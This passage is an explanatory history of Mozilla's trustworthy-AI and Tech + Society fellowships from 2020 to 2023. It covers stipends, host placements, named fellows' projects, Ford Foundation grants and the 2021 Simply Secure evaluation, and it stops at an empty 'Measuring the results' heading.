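# Mozilla's fellowships for trustworthy AI, 2020–2023: tracks, stipends and host organizations

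## The fellowship as it stood in 2020

The Mozilla Foundation is a US nonprofit that works for an open and accessible internet. It owns the Mozilla Corporation, the for-profit company that makes the Firefox browser, and each has its own board, according to Fortune's *Mozilla adds 4 new directors from diverse backgrounds to its nonprofit board* (2023). Since 2011 the Foundation has paid Mozilla Fellows, who are technologists, researchers, activists and policy experts from outside its staff, to work for a fixed period on technology in the public interest.

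A Mozilla fellowship funds a person, who receives a stipend (a fixed living payment) and carries out a project without becoming an employee. Mozilla's awards instead fund projects, and the group behind a project can be large or can change as the work goes on. According to a staff member quoted in *The Fellowships & Awards Origin Story* (Byrd and Rankin, 2021), awards had been about creating technology from the start, while fellowships had leaned toward policy or research.

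### Trustworthy AI

From 2019 Mozilla steered the fellowships toward what it calls trustworthy AI. The Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Welcomes Five New Senior Fellows in Tech Policy* (2022) defines this as AI that is "demonstrably worthy of trust" and that takes account of accountability, agency, and individual and collective well-being. This definition is a statement of values more than a test an engineer could apply to a product, and it was broad enough for fellows to study subjects as different as border surveillance and online advertising.

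In 2019, Mozilla adopted a theory of change for trustworthy AI, a written account of how its activities were supposed to bring about that goal. Mozilla expected some of the pressure on companies to come from consumers, as it explained in *Driving Levers for Change*, but thought consumer demand and market incentives would not be enough without regulation. In the conclusion of a white paper published in December 2020, the Mozilla Foundation judged that the most important thing it could do was demonstrate trustworthy AI in working products. The fellowships were therefore one of several instruments, and not the one Mozilla gave the most weight.

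### From the Open Web Fellows to a single program

In 2011, Mozilla and the Knight Foundation placed Mozilla's first fellows, a group of designers and technologists, at the New York Times, the Guardian, Al Jazeera and other news outlets. Over the next four years, Mozilla added fellowships and small grants in science and education. By 2015, as Byrd and Rankin recount, it had acknowledged internally that journalism, education and science lay outside its mandate. At that time, the Ford Foundation was looking for a technology partner to help civil society organizations prepare for digital threats and opportunities.

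The two launched the Ford-Mozilla Open Web Fellows program in 2015. Its terms appear in Mozilla's *Open Web Fellows*, a report on the first year. Each fellow received $60,000 in ten monthly installments and worked inside a nonprofit, the host organization. Fellows were employees of neither Mozilla nor the host, and they paid their own taxes. Mozilla added supplements that varied with family size:

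- $5,000 to $10,000 for housing
- $2,000 to $6,000 for relocation
- $3,500 to $7,000 for health insurance
- $5,600 to $13,600 for childcare

A fellow at the top of all four ranges would have received $36,600 on top of the stipend, not counting travel costs and up to $3,500 for research and equipment. Mozilla paid this much because it was competing with the private sector. Its report cites a Ford Foundation finding that 4 percent of computer science graduates went to work for the US federal government, while about 70 percent joined private companies.

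The call for applicants, preserved in Opportunity Desk's *2015 Ford-Mozilla Open Web International Fellows Program*, listed five hosts: the American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International, Free Press, the Open Technology Institute and Public Knowledge. The Association for Progressive Communications became the sixth. Mozilla received 553 applications from 87 countries for the six places, about 92 per place.

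After this start, some at Mozilla wanted to fund only individuals and stop making grants to organizations. Colleagues and funders objected that Mozilla would lose its means of supporting group work. Mozilla kept both kinds of funding, and in 2017 it put the separate fellowships and awards teams under one director. Byrd and Rankin write that later efforts to align the two had "varying levels of success."

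The fellowship grew by adding tracks, each with its own applicants and terms. At the launch of the tech policy track, the Benton Institute's *Mozilla’s new tech policy fellowship brings together leading experts* described its fellows as people with deep experience in government and internet policy who would spend a year working independently. In September 2017 Mozilla (2017) announced 15 fellows in science, advocacy and media, with the Open Web Fellows still under the joint Ford-Mozilla name. A year later Mozilla (2018) presented 25 people from openness, science and tech policy as one cohort.

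### The 2019–2020 round

The main group of fellows in 2020 had started on 1 October 2019. It had 29 members from more than ten countries, according to the Melbourne Social Equity Institute's *Piers Gooding Receives Mozilla Fellowship*. In its call for applicants, Mozilla had set a ten-month term, from October 2019 through July 2020, and asked for people who fitted one of three profiles. In practice, the profiles differed in where the fellow would work.

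**Open Web activists** joined a human rights or civil society organization for the length of the fellowship, an arrangement Mozilla calls embedding. Ten of the 29 fellows were in this track.

**Scientists and researchers** stayed at the institutions that already employed them and brought open-source practices into their research. Mozilla called this track Open Science. For example, Piers Gooding, a legal scholar at the University of Melbourne, studied online mental health services, including AI-based suicide alerts and "digital phenotyping", and asked what safeguards the law should provide in areas such as privacy and non-discrimination. The Mozilla Foundation's *Piers Gooding* lists him as an Open Science Fellow.

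**Tech policy professionals** worked independently on legal, academic or governmental solutions. Frederike Kaltheuner, a Tech Policy Fellow for 2019–2020 according to Werkleitz's *Frederike Kaltheuner*, examined AI systems that classify people's identities and emotions. Kaltheuner wanted policymakers to focus less on "fixing" such systems and to ask which problems AI is unfit to solve. The Mozilla Foundation grouped this project with three other policy projects. Chenai Chair assessed South African privacy and data protection from a feminist perspective, Oleg Zhilin monitored misinformation around the Canadian election, and Karolina Iwanska, a lawyer at the Panoptykon Foundation in Poland, looked for ways to pay for online publishing without tracking readers.

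Some fellows fell outside the three profiles. Remy Muhire and Josh Meyer, for example, worked on Common Voice, Mozilla's project for open speech data. The Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Fellowship and Awards News and Updates* lists both as active fellows in September 2020.

It is unclear when the round ended. A call for host organizations gave the fellowship year as October 2019 to September 2020, two months longer than the term in the call for fellows. The Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Fellowship and Awards News November 2020* (2020) still referred to Petra Molnar and Divij Joshi, two members of the cohort, as fellows. The foundation's newsletter for the turn of the year called both of them former fellows but still referred to Anouk Ruhaak, who had started in the same round, as a fellow. Mozilla may have extended some fellowships, or its staff may have been slow to update the titles.

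### What the fellows received

The base stipend was $60,000 for researchers and technology activists and $90,000 for policy professionals. Mozilla adjusted both sums for location and other factors. It also offered money for health care, childcare, fellowship-related travel, equipment and project costs.

These figures come from Opportunities for Africans, a website that reposted the 2019 call for host organizations, and Mozilla's own pages support them only in part. The $60,000 matches what Mozilla reported paying its first Open Web Fellows in 2015, which would mean that the base for activists had not risen in the meantime. In its call to fellows, Mozilla promised only "competitive funding and benefits." The repost is the only source for the $90,000 for policy professionals and for the location adjustment. No formula for the adjustment is public, so what any individual fellow received cannot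 be worked out from the base figure.

According to a general description of fellows' duties that Mozilla wrote after this round, each fellow drew up a project plan with a theory of change and measures of impact, reported to a program officer (the Mozilla staff member who follows the fellow's progress) and met that officer regularly.

### Ten fellows and their hosts

Mozilla chose the host organizations for 2019–2020 under the theme "better machine decision making", which it explained as building AI with ethics and responsibility in mind. By the time it presented the fellows, it was describing the same goal as trustworthy AI. The Ford Foundation remained the main funder of the track, and the Siegel Family Endowment joined it that year. The Mozilla Foundation listed these placements:

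| Fellow (listed country) | Host (location) | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Amelia Winger-Bearskin (US) | MIT Co-Creation Studio (Cambridge, Massachusetts) | A rubric for ethical dependencies in software |
| Anouk Ruhaak (UK) | AlgorithmWatch (Berlin) | A platform for donating data to research |
| Aurum Linh (US) | Digital Freedom Fund (Berlin) | Guides to AI and litigation for lawyers and technologists |
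| Daniel Leufer (Belgium) | Access Now (Brussels) | Resources against myths about AI |
| Emmi Clay Bevensee (US) | Anti-Defamation League (New York) | Open-source tools against online fascism and disinformation |
| Francesco Lapenta (Denmark) | DataEthics (Copenhagen) | A guide to accountable AI in financial technology |
| Harriet Kingaby (UK) | Consumers International (London) | Unintended consequences of AI in advertising |
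| Leil Zahra Mortada (Germany) | WITNESS (New York) | Content takedowns in North Africa and West Asia |
| Narrira Lemos de Souza (Brazil) | Derechos Digitales (Santiago) | Misinformation and online targeting in Latin America |
| Petra Molnar (Canada) | European Digital Rights (Brussels) | AI, biometrics and surveillance in migration |

Six of the ten hosts were in Europe, three in the United States and one in Chile. None was in Africa or Asia, a gap that Mozilla and Ford began to address with the Tech + Society placements of October 2020. Several hosts had said in advance that they would accept remote work, and Mozilla listed half of the fellows in a different country from their host. MIT warned that fellows without US citizenship might have to work remotely because it could not guarantee visa support.

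Before fellows applied, each host described the work it had in mind, the skills it wanted and the staff the fellow would work with. The Mozilla Foundation published these descriptions in *Fellowships Host Organizations 2019/20*, so readers can compare what a host asked for with what it got.

The Digital Freedom Fund, which pays for lawsuits that advance digital rights in Europe, got almost exactly what it asked for. Litigators did not know where to begin when an AI system harmed someone's rights, so the fund wanted a technologist and a legal expert to map the most serious threats and the most promising ways to challenge them. Aurum Linh took the placement and worked with Jonathan McCully, the fund's legal adviser, who was also a Mozilla fellow. They built Atlas Lab, an online platform that teaches lawyers how automated decision-making systems work without requiring them to code, tracks court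 cases around the world and helps lawyers write better freedom of information requests. When the Mozilla Foundation reported on the project in early 2021, Linh was still looking for partners to continue it.

AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group that studies automated decisions, had planned a browser plugin that would let users donate data, for instance from their social media accounts, to researchers who could not otherwise examine a recommender system from the outside. The host asked for web development and project management. Ruhaak had a background in software development but came to the fellowship as an advocate of data trusts, a model in which a steward looks after data on other people's behalf. AlgorithmWatch's *Meet our Mozilla Fellow* described the task more loosely, as advancing the group's work on data donations, and the fellowship later produced a study of data trusts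 in Germany and under European data protection law. The placement seems to have moved from building the platform toward studying how to govern one.

Consumers International, a federation of more than 200 consumer groups, hoped for an accountability framework that could inform standards and testing for AI products in general. Harriet Kingaby instead wrote a report on one industry, *AI & Advertising: A Consumer Perspective*, which applied the host's existing framework for digital trust and identified seven major threats to consumers. She found patents for collecting facial data through home televisions to target advertisements. The report was narrower than the original request, though arguably more useful to a consumer group that wanted something concrete to campaign on.

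### Fellows appointed during 2020

Mozilla also appointed fellows outside the annual round, individually or in small groups, to work on trustworthy AI and related questions. The public record of these appointments is less complete than the record of the ten placements.

The University of Birmingham announced Sylvie Delacroix's appointment on 28 April 2020 in *Professor Sylvie Delacroix appointed Mozilla Fellow* (2020). Delacroix works at the intersection of law and ethics. The Mozilla Foundation describes the fellowship as research on the design of computer systems for "morally-loaded contexts" and does not mention a host. The university's notice refers to fellows in the plural, so others probably joined at the same time, but their names are unconfirmed.

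In October Mozilla announced two new fellows in trustworthy AI. One was Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who had audited commercial facial recognition systems and found them much less accurate for darker-skinned women than for white men. Raji used the fellowship to develop tools for holding AI systems to account. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Fellow Profiles*, part of the work was a bug bounty project of the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against bias in AI. Bug bounties come from computer security, where companies pay outsiders who report flaws.

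Raji's CV describes the Mozilla position as independent researcher and lists a separate fellowship at the league from October 2020 to September 2021, so the league was not Raji's host in the Open Web sense. The CV dates the Mozilla fellowship from 2021 to 2023, but Mozilla was already calling Raji a fellow in its newsletters in the autumn of 2020. Mozilla may have announced the fellowship some months before it formally started.

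The second October fellow may have been Julia Reinhardt, a former German diplomat who had worked on negotiations over the EU's data protection regulation. As a Mozilla Fellow in Residence, she assessed what European approaches to trustworthy AI could offer businesses and advocates in Silicon Valley. Linking her to the October announcement is a guess, because MIT Technology Review's *Julia Reinhardt* gives no date for her appointment.

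Amber Case and Matt Mankins followed around the turn of the year, with money from Coil, a company that wanted an alternative to advertising as the web's main source of income. Strictly speaking, they were not trustworthy AI fellows, but the Mozilla Foundation said they would "join others examining Trustworthy AI". It justified their topic by arguing that AI-driven advertising depends on invasive tracking and that a healthier web therefore needs other ways to earn money. Case, the author of *Calm Technology*, planned to survey alternative business models and draw up a roadmap for people who publish their work online. Mankins, who had led engineering for advertising and other revenue at the publisher Condé Nast, planned to study why web payments are cumbersome and to release prototypes as open source. Mozilla published no host, stipend or end date for either fellow.

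## Tech + Society: technologists placed in civil society organizations

In the autumn of 2020, Mozilla began placing ten technologists with civil society organizations in Mexico, Brazil, Kenya, India, Lebanon and Jordan through its Tech + Society Fellowship. As in the Open Web track, each fellow worked with a nonprofit and the Ford Foundation provided funding. But the placements could last two years instead of about one, and the projects did not have to be about AI.

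### What Ford and Mozilla wanted

In the call for fellows, preserved in Techcity's *Apply Now! Mozilla Fellows for Tech + Society*, Ford and Mozilla described a "third space" where civil society organizations and technologists would work together on social problems that involve technology. They hoped that within ten years, organizations in the Global South would be able to use technology for their causes while limiting its risks. Each fellow was to be a "senior technology strategist", closer to a consultant than to IT staff, who helped the host work out how technology affected its mission and what to do about it.

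In the Ford Foundation's *Reimagining tech and social justice in the Global South*, J. Bob Alotta, then a vice president of the Mozilla Foundation, explained why civil society groups need outside money. Many have to compete with private-sector pay and have almost nothing to spend. Alotta gave the example of groups for lesbian, bisexual and queer women, whose median budget in 2017 was $11,000. Alotta also argued that people who keep an organization going on so little are already good at innovation, and hoped that fellows would learn from their hosts as well as teach them.

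All ten placements were at organizations that Ford already funded. Mozilla did not list this as a condition in its guidance for hosts, so it is unclear whether Ford required it.

### How Mozilla chose hosts and fellows

Mozilla took applications from hosts before it took applications from fellows:

- 27 February 2020: deadline for host organizations
- 28 May: deadline for fellows to register
- 2 June: deadline for fellows' full applications
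- 31 July: date by which fellows were to hear the result
- 9 October: public announcement of the ten fellows

The fellowships started later than Mozilla had planned. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Fellowships host organization FAQ*, it meant to interview hosts in April, choose hosts and fellows in May, and start in July. At a panel the Mozilla Foundation and Ford held in early 2021, Hanan Elmasu, who directed the Fellowships and Awards program, mentioned delays from launching during the pandemic and said the fellowships began in September.

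Applicants had to be experienced technologists who knew the culture of the host's country and either lived there or had permission to work there. They also needed experience in finding problems and solutions where technology meets social justice, and had to be available to work nearly full time. The term was one to two years, and Mozilla expected most fellows to stay for two. After School Africa's *Mozilla Fellows for Tech + Society Fellowship 2020 for Developing Countries* (2020) gives the duration as ten months, which was the previous round's term and probably comes from an older description.

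Reviewers from Mozilla, its partner organizations and relevant fields read the applications and could invite applicants to an interview. They looked for people who had a record of work in the region and intended to continue it after the fellowship. Applicants also had to bring a problem that would benefit from partnership with the host and explain how their project would produce measurable results. Neither the calls nor the announcement gives the number of applicants, so it is unclear how competitive the fellowship was.

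### The arrangement between Mozilla, fellow and host

Each fellow signed an agreement with Mozilla before starting. Mozilla paid the stipend directly to the fellow and added money for fellowship travel, health insurance and project expenses. Like the first Open Web Fellows, the fellows were not employees of Mozilla or the host. The host therefore got a nearly full-time senior colleague without having to pay them.

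Fellows could work remotely, and Mozilla told prospective hosts that many fellows visited the office only occasionally. It tried to match people with organizations near where they lived, but did not help with relocation or visas. Fellows contributed to the host's work, and Mozilla also expected them to join weekly calls, take part in events such as the Mozilla Festival, and write publicly about their work as it went along.

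Hosts seem to have received some money too. The Mozilla Foundation's tax return for 2021, *Form 990* (2022), lists nine grants outside the United States for "Fellowships (host organization)", eight of $20,000 and one of $19,964. It does not name the recipients, but their regions roughly match those of the program's hosts. Two grants went to South America and one to South Asia, for example, though three went to Canada or Mexico and the program had only two Mexican hosts.

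The size of the fellows' stipend in 2020 is unknown. Mozilla promised hosts that it would pay a "fixed stipend" and promised applicants "competitive compensation and benefits", but gave neither group a figure. The amount cannot be worked out from the tax return, where Mozilla did not separate Tech + Society from its other fellowships. In 2021, three fellowship recipients in the Middle East and North Africa received a total of $62,311, about $20,800 each, while two in Canada or Mexico received $203,492, about $101,700 each. These averages are too far apart to come from a single stipend paid over the same period.

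### The ten fellows

The Mozilla Foundation (2020) announced these placements:

| Fellow | Country | Host | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julie Ricard | Mexico | EQUIS Justicia para las Mujeres | A social network for learning through books and films |
| Alexandra Argüelles | Mexico | Centro de Derechos Humanos Miguel Agustín Pro Juárez | Ways for human rights defenders to control their own technology |
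| Tarcizio Silva | Brazil | Ação Educativa | Digital safety and algorithmic harms to minorities |
| Amarela | Brazil | Federação de Órgãos para Assistência Social e Educacional (FASE) | Workshops and discussion on inequalities built into technology |
| Shemeer Babu | India | Mahila SEWA Trust | Digital training and finance for 1.7 million members |
| Odanga Madung | Kenya | Poverty Eradication Network | Use of data in civil society advocacy |
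| Brian Obilo | Kenya | Katiba Institute | Cybersecurity for human rights defenders and citizens |
| Nadine Moawad | Lebanon | Culture Resource | Expression, labor and the public domain online, with Arab artists |
| Jessica Chemali | Lebanon | Legal Agenda | Data tools for public debate on policy |
| Reem Almasri | Jordan | International Media Support / Febrayer Network | Journalism training on the history and control of the internet |

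Of the ten tasks, only Silva's was about AI or algorithms, though Madung went on to investigate how social media algorithms spread disinformation. Most of the other tasks dealt with more basic needs, such as security, digital skills and access to information. This fits the program's first aim, which was to strengthen the host organizations.

On a later page about the cohort, the Mozilla Foundation lists all ten hosts but profiles only nine fellows. It leaves out the fellow at Mahila SEWA Trust and gives no reason. In July 2022, Mozilla credited Shemeer Padincharedil, evidently the same person under another surname, with developing an app for the trust. The later page also lists Ricard under Brazil instead of Mexico.

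### Working out what the hosts needed

Fellows spent about the first three months getting to know their hosts and analyzing where technology could help, according to *Fellowship Learnings* by Amy Raikar and Roselyn Odoyo, the Mozilla program officers for the track. By early 2021, all ten fellows had a plan for the two years.

The Katiba Institute promotes Kenya's constitution through litigation, research and community outreach. At the panel, Obilo said he began his analysis by listing the strengths and weaknesses of the institute's use of technology, but this gave him little to work with. He started again by asking how technology could improve each of the institute's three areas of work. Some outreach staff worried that technology would take over their jobs, so he presented it as an addition to what they already did well.

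The fellowship also changed Obilo's practice. He had published security-testing tools online without thinking much about who might use them. After seeing how attackers could turn such tools against civil society groups, he cleaned up what he had published.

At EQUIS, a feminist organization that works on women's access to justice, Ricard held workshops with staff from management, programs and administration as well as communications. Ricard was designing a social network, and the discussions led to the idea of writing its content moderation rules from a feminist perspective. Giovanna Salazar, EQUIS's communications coordinator, thought it helped that Ricard had worked with the whole organization.

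Chemali's placement was unusual because she was already deputy executive director of her host, Legal Agenda. Even so, once she became a fellow, she noticed a gap between how she talked about technology and what her colleagues understood. She said all the fellows had found communication with their hosts difficult.

### Odanga Madung in Kenya

Madung is a data journalist in Nairobi and a co-founder of Odipo Dev, a data consultancy. Mozilla rejected his first application in 2019. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Fellow Odanga Madung*, he applied again and got a place with the Poverty Eradication Network (PEN), which encourages citizens to take part in local government and presses for transparency in public planning and budgets.

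Madung's announced task was to help civil society groups use data in their advocacy and to make research easier for them and the public to obtain. As part of this work, he published *Hype vs Nuance*, a report on civil society and technology, with PEN in 2021. But he became better known for a series of investigations into disinformation in Kenya. These covered Twitter campaigns against journalists and judges, others about reproductive rights, and election disinformation on TikTok.

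One of Madung's investigations, with Obilo, concerned the Pandora Papers, a 2021 leak that implicated Kenya's president in the use of offshore tax havens. They found that paid influencers were running campaigns to discredit the reporting, and that Twitter's trending algorithm was amplifying the campaigns. Their research led Twitter to act against hundreds of accounts, according to an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review by Raikar, Odoyo and Alberto Cerda Silva of the Ford Foundation. The three ran or funded the fellowship, and Ford sponsored the series the article appeared in.

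TikTok responded to Madung's work by adding staff and removing a couple of hundred accounts. Madung called such steps "cosmetic measures". He thought the companies needed to change their algorithms, business models and policies rather than leave users to protect themselves.

PEN's gains are less clear. Ford and Mozilla aimed to strengthen the host organization, and Madung wanted PEN to be able to continue his work after he left. The published results are mostly investigations a journalist could have done from a newsroom, although they did defend the kind of public debate PEN's work depends on.

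### Tarcizio Silva in Brazil

Before the fellowship, Silva had worked in media and advertising for about twelve years, and he was writing a doctorate on algorithms and resistance to them. His host, Ação Educativa, is a human rights organization in São Paulo that works on education. His placement focused on how public school teachers could discuss technology and racism with their students.

Silva invited teachers across Brazil to propose lesson plans for students aged 6 to 17. The plan was to choose 35 and put them online for free, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Meet Tarcizio Silva*. He also interviewed teachers, some of whose students had no internet access at home or at school. One teacher's students said they hardly used technology because they had no smartphone or computer. The teacher responded by describing woodworkers' skills as a kind of technology, which allowed the discussion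 to begin without any devices.

In a second project, Silva surveyed 113 Afro-Brazilian technology specialists about the difficulties they faced. The most common complaint was that people did not listen when Black Brazilians talked about technology. Mozilla published the survey in November 2021.

Silva prefers the term "algorithmic racism" to "algorithmic bias" because he wants to include society's trust in technology as well as faults in the data or software. A more accurate facial recognition system would be less biased in the narrow sense, but Silva would still oppose its use in public spaces because it can become a tool for imprisoning people. The Mozilla Foundation's *When AI Replicates Racial Discrimination* (2022) presents the book in which he developed this argument, which came out during the fellowship.

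Silva's effect on his host is easier to see than Madung's. He ran workshops on data protection law and online safety for educators and young people, and used a Ford Foundation assessment tool to audit Ação Educativa's cybersecurity. He also said he learned from the host, which examined racial justice inside civil society organizations as well as outside them. Mozilla later gave him a second fellowship, in tech policy.

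### What Mozilla learned from the first cohort

Mozilla published three articles on lessons learned in June and July 2022, shortly before the cohort finished. Raikar and Odoyo's clearest conclusion was that one year would have been too short. Fellows did not know some of the concepts that social justice groups used, and the hosts had the same trouble with technical language, so both needed time for what Raikar and Odoyo call "translation".

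The pandemic made the placements harder. Most hosts had worked with their communities in person and could not easily move online. Odoyo and Raikar wrote in the second article of the Mozilla Foundation's *Fellowship Learnings* that funders in richer countries were also cutting their support. Even before the pandemic, hosts had struggled to raise money for digital work because funders were used to paying for more traditional human rights programs. Mozilla responded by expanding the fellows' supplements to cover mental health care, support for dependents, including parents, and home care during illness.

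Mozilla also hired a consultant to organize peer support for fellows and hosts, and set aside extra money for follow-up work after the fellowship, which each fellow planned with their host. The Mozilla Foundation brought fellows and hosts together in Berlin in September 2022, the first time the group had met in person.

After the cohort ended, an outside firm, Maendeleo, evaluated the program. Raikar and Odoyo drew on its work in the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Fellowships in the Global South*, published in November 2023. They conceded that the "third space" Mozilla had wanted to create already existed, and that the program could achieve more by supporting the movements at work there. They also wrote that some fellows and hosts had struggled to work together, and that Mozilla needed a better matching process and clearer expectations. Language had been a barrier with some hosts in Latin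 America and Africa, despite some translation and interpretation.

### Later terms: the 2024–2026 cohort

Mozilla opened applications for a second cohort on 15 December 2023. The terms it published for that cohort are much more detailed than those of 2020, but they do not show what the first cohort received or signed.

The stipend was $60,000 a year for 18 to 24 months, or $90,000 to $120,000 in total. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Tech + Society Fellowship*, fellows could also get supplements for health, childcare and other well-being needs, and money for travel, equipment and their own projects.

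At the start, the fellow and host wrote a work plan with objectives and outputs. Both then had regular calls with a Mozilla program officer. At the midpoint and at the end, the fellow had to submit a report that included a budget report, along with a research summary and copies of anything published. Fellows could publish in any language but had to report in English.

The grant agreement also required fellows to release project content under a Creative Commons license, which lets others reuse it on stated conditions, and project code under an open source license. Applicants with concerns about releasing their work could explain them in the application, and Mozilla would take them into account.

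Several of the new rules addressed problems from the first round. Mozilla raised the minimum term from 12 months to 18. Shortlisted applicants interviewed with both Mozilla and the prospective host, which gave each side a chance to notice a poor match. Applications still had to be in English, but Mozilla encouraged applicants to use translation tools and told reviewers to judge the ideas instead of the language. Mozilla had named 11 possible hosts for up to ten places, and it eventually matched ten fellows with ten of those hosts.

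### Ford's grants

The Ford Foundation approved $2,000,000 for the first Tech + Society round in September 2019, about five months before the deadline for hosts. In July 2023 it approved another $2,000,000 for the second round, and in March 2024 it added $400,000.

The Ford Foundation also gave core support to Mozilla's fellowships as a whole, approving $1,500,000 in September 2020 and a further $1,750,000 in August 2022. The four grants total $7,650,000, of which $4,400,000 was specifically for Tech + Society.

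A reasonable guess for the 2020 fellows' stipend is $60,000 a year, though no published document confirms it. That was the later stipend, and it matches the base that Mozilla reportedly offered technology activists in 2019. It would also have fitted within the first grant, which works out at $200,000 for each of the ten placements. Two years of stipends at that rate would have used $1,200,000, and payments of $20,000 to each host another $200,000, leaving $600,000 for supplements, events, staff and other costs.

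## The pause and the evaluation of 2020–2021

In November 2020, a month after announcing the Tech + Society fellows, Mozilla paused most of its fellowships and awards, though the two-year placements already under way continued. It hired Simply Secure, a design nonprofit, to evaluate the previous five years of fellowships and awards, and published the results on 4 October 2021.

### Why Mozilla paused the programs

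New managers made the decision. J. Bob Alotta joined the foundation in November 2019 and recruited Hanan Elmasu to direct the Fellowships and Awards program in August 2020. When announcing the results for the Mozilla Foundation, Elmasu explained that the team wanted evidence of how the programs had affected their field, so that it could improve them. The team expected the evaluation to take a couple of months, but it took nearly a year.

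In an interview for Byrd and Rankin's *Management Response* (2021), Alotta described Mozilla in its early years of grantmaking as "a tech company figuring out how to be a foundation". Alotta wanted to keep what had worked and hoped the evaluation would "validate decision making" and support changes the team had already made. Because managers had begun changing the program before they had the findings, some of what Mozilla did after 2021 did not result from the evaluation.

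### How Simply Secure carried out the study

The evaluation covered programs from the beginning of 2016 to mid-2020, which left out the Tech + Society placements. Simply Secure reviewed Mozilla's strategy documents, spreadsheets and applications, and then held 47 anonymous interviews. The Mozilla Foundation's *Evaluation Process* (2021) breaks down the interviewees:

- 22 current and former fellows and award recipients
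- 13 current and former staff of the Mozilla Foundation
- 2 current and former staff of the Mozilla Corporation
- 15 funders and people from similar or allied organizations

These groups add up to 52, so some people presumably belonged to more than one. Simply Secure also received 84 responses to three surveys: 62 from fellows and award recipients, 15 from the wider Mozilla community and 7 from host organizations. Two outside consultants, Ayana Byrd and Kenrya Rankin, then held further interviews and wrote an account of the program's history and impact.

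Of the 47 interviewees, 32 were in the United States, Canada or Mexico, and none were in South or East Asia. Participation was voluntary, and Mozilla did not have full contact details for past participants. Five of the 22 fellows and award recipients had taken part in programs that Mozilla had since retired. Simply Secure usually wrote that "some" or "many" fellows had a complaint, without giving numbers, so it is hard to tell how common most of the problems were.

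Mozilla had asked whether fellows placed with hosts had a different impact from those who worked independently. Simply Secure explained in the Mozilla Foundation's *Participant Experience* (2021) that its sample was too small to answer this. It still concluded that people in different programs had mostly similar experiences, and it encouraged Mozilla to run the programs as a more unified set. The evidence for this advice is thin, because the small sample could not rule out differences between tracks and some of the most serious complaints came only from fellows with hosts.

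The evaluation was also not fully independent. The Ford Foundation paid for it and also funded the fellowships, through a grant that ran from August 2020 to December 2022, according to the foundation's *Core Support for the Mozilla Fellowships Program*. Simply Secure had worked with Mozilla on earlier projects, and its executive director, Georgia Bullen, had mentored a 2016 Mozilla fellow, as the nonprofit disclosed under its later name, Superbloom. Both organizations had reasons to want the program to continue, but the criticisms Mozilla published are blunt.

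### Short terms and the "cliff"

Fellows often said that ten months to a year was too short, a criticism that also applies to Mozilla's ten-month term for 2019–2020. In that time they had to settle in, do the work, find a place in a new community and secure their next job. Some suggested two years instead, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Program Structure* (2021), with the first year for building the project and making connections, and the second for refining it, expanding it and tracking the results.

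Many fellows and award recipients described the end of their funding as a "cliff". Fellows said they had to start planning their next step six months before the end, or just four months into a ten-month fellowship. Some fellows with hosts felt they had held a "fake job" that left them stranded when the fellowship ended. People with families or mortgages found the fellowship risky because it offered less security than ordinary employment.

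Byrd and Rankin's evaluation, *Key Opportunities* (2021), recommended that Mozilla and each fellow plan for the end of the fellowship before it began, and that Mozilla help with placements and introductions. Superbloom also found that there was little follow-on funding for people leaving such programs and that companies paid more than civil society did, so these steps would probably make leaving the fellowship easier without removing the difficulty.

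### What Mozilla counted as success

Many fellows did not know what Mozilla wanted from them. One from 2016 asked, "Do they like my project?" Another, from 2019, said Mozilla needed to "sit down and think about what a successful project is". Mozilla had adopted its theory of change for trustworthy AI by then, but fellows could not tell from a goal for the whole organization what a good project looked like.

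Part of the trouble was that Mozilla went through three strategies during the period, and its funders had their own goals, which did not always match. According to Byrd and Rankin's *Executive Summary* (2021), other funders and organizations in the field had noticed the changes in leadership and staff and thought the program lacked focus.

Fellows also complained of favoritism, especially toward Senior Fellows and Fellows in Residence, whom Mozilla often appointed individually. Some wondered what Senior Fellows did. Mozilla's executives did not explain how they allocated discretionary money, so some fellows felt they had to lobby the executives directly. Senior Fellows, in turn, complained that they missed part of the fellowship by working outside a cohort. Simply Secure suggested that Senior Fellows mentor the other fellows.

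A few fellows and award recipients felt they lacked independence in their research, particularly where it touched on the Mozilla Corporation's policy positions. Staff recognized the problem when recruiting and were unsure how closely an applicant's views should match Mozilla's.

Most participants nevertheless spoke well of the program and its staff, and many called the experience "life changing". They most valued having the time and money to work on a project full-time. Several former fellows moved into prominent jobs in AI policy, including Terah Lyons, who became executive director of the Partnership on AI, and Amba Kak, who became director of global policy and programs at the AI Now Institute. The fellowship's contribution to these careers is hard to judge, because Mozilla chose people who were already promising and the evaluators did not compare them with rejected applicants.

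### Fellows and their hosts

Hosts, fellows and Mozilla's own staff were often unsure whether a fellow was a member of the host's staff or more of a mentor and collaborator, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Host Organizations* (2021). Some hosts treated fellows as full staff and gave them tasks that left little time for their own projects. Others assumed that experts needed no guidance and left fellows alone. These fellows could not count on Mozilla for guidance either, because its program was loosely structured.

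Some stipends were much higher than salaries at the host organization, which made the relationship between fellows and hosts harder. Some hosts thought the higher pay entitled them to ask for more work. Simply Secure noted that Mozilla had "largely" addressed the problem but did not explain how. The problem is hard to avoid altogether, since a stipend that appeals to a software engineer can easily exceed what a small nonprofit pays.

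It was also unclear what would happen to a project after the fellowship, including who would own the fellow's code and make decisions about it. One 2017 fellow, whose relationship with the host had gone badly by the end, received no feedback and never saw the project's data.

When the fellow and host had the same goals, both gained. Hosts became more technically capable, and their staff and communities were sometimes the first users of what the fellows built. Some fellows moved permanently into public interest work. One host said its fellow had come from commercial software and was now "an advocate and a developer". Fellows who had agreed on expectations with their hosts in advance described a "healthy tension" that made them more productive.

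*External Impact of F&A* (Byrd and Rankin, 2021) describes two of the best examples. After hosting Tim Sammut, Amnesty International set up a technology division that works on AI. At the American Civil Liberties Union in Boston, Paola Villarreal mapped police arrests, and the organization used the map in a lawsuit against the police department. Byrd and Rankin credit her work with helping to reverse the convictions of 22,000 people, though they do not explain how much depended on the map. Both fellows belonged to the first Open Web cohort of 2015, so their fellowships predate the period Simply Secure evaluated.

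Hosts urged Mozilla to favor small organizations, where one fellow could make a large difference. The gap between stipend and salaries is probably also widest there. To prevent misunderstandings, the evaluators recommended a working agreement and a job description for each hosted fellow, with regular check-ins written into the grant agreement.

### Measuring the results

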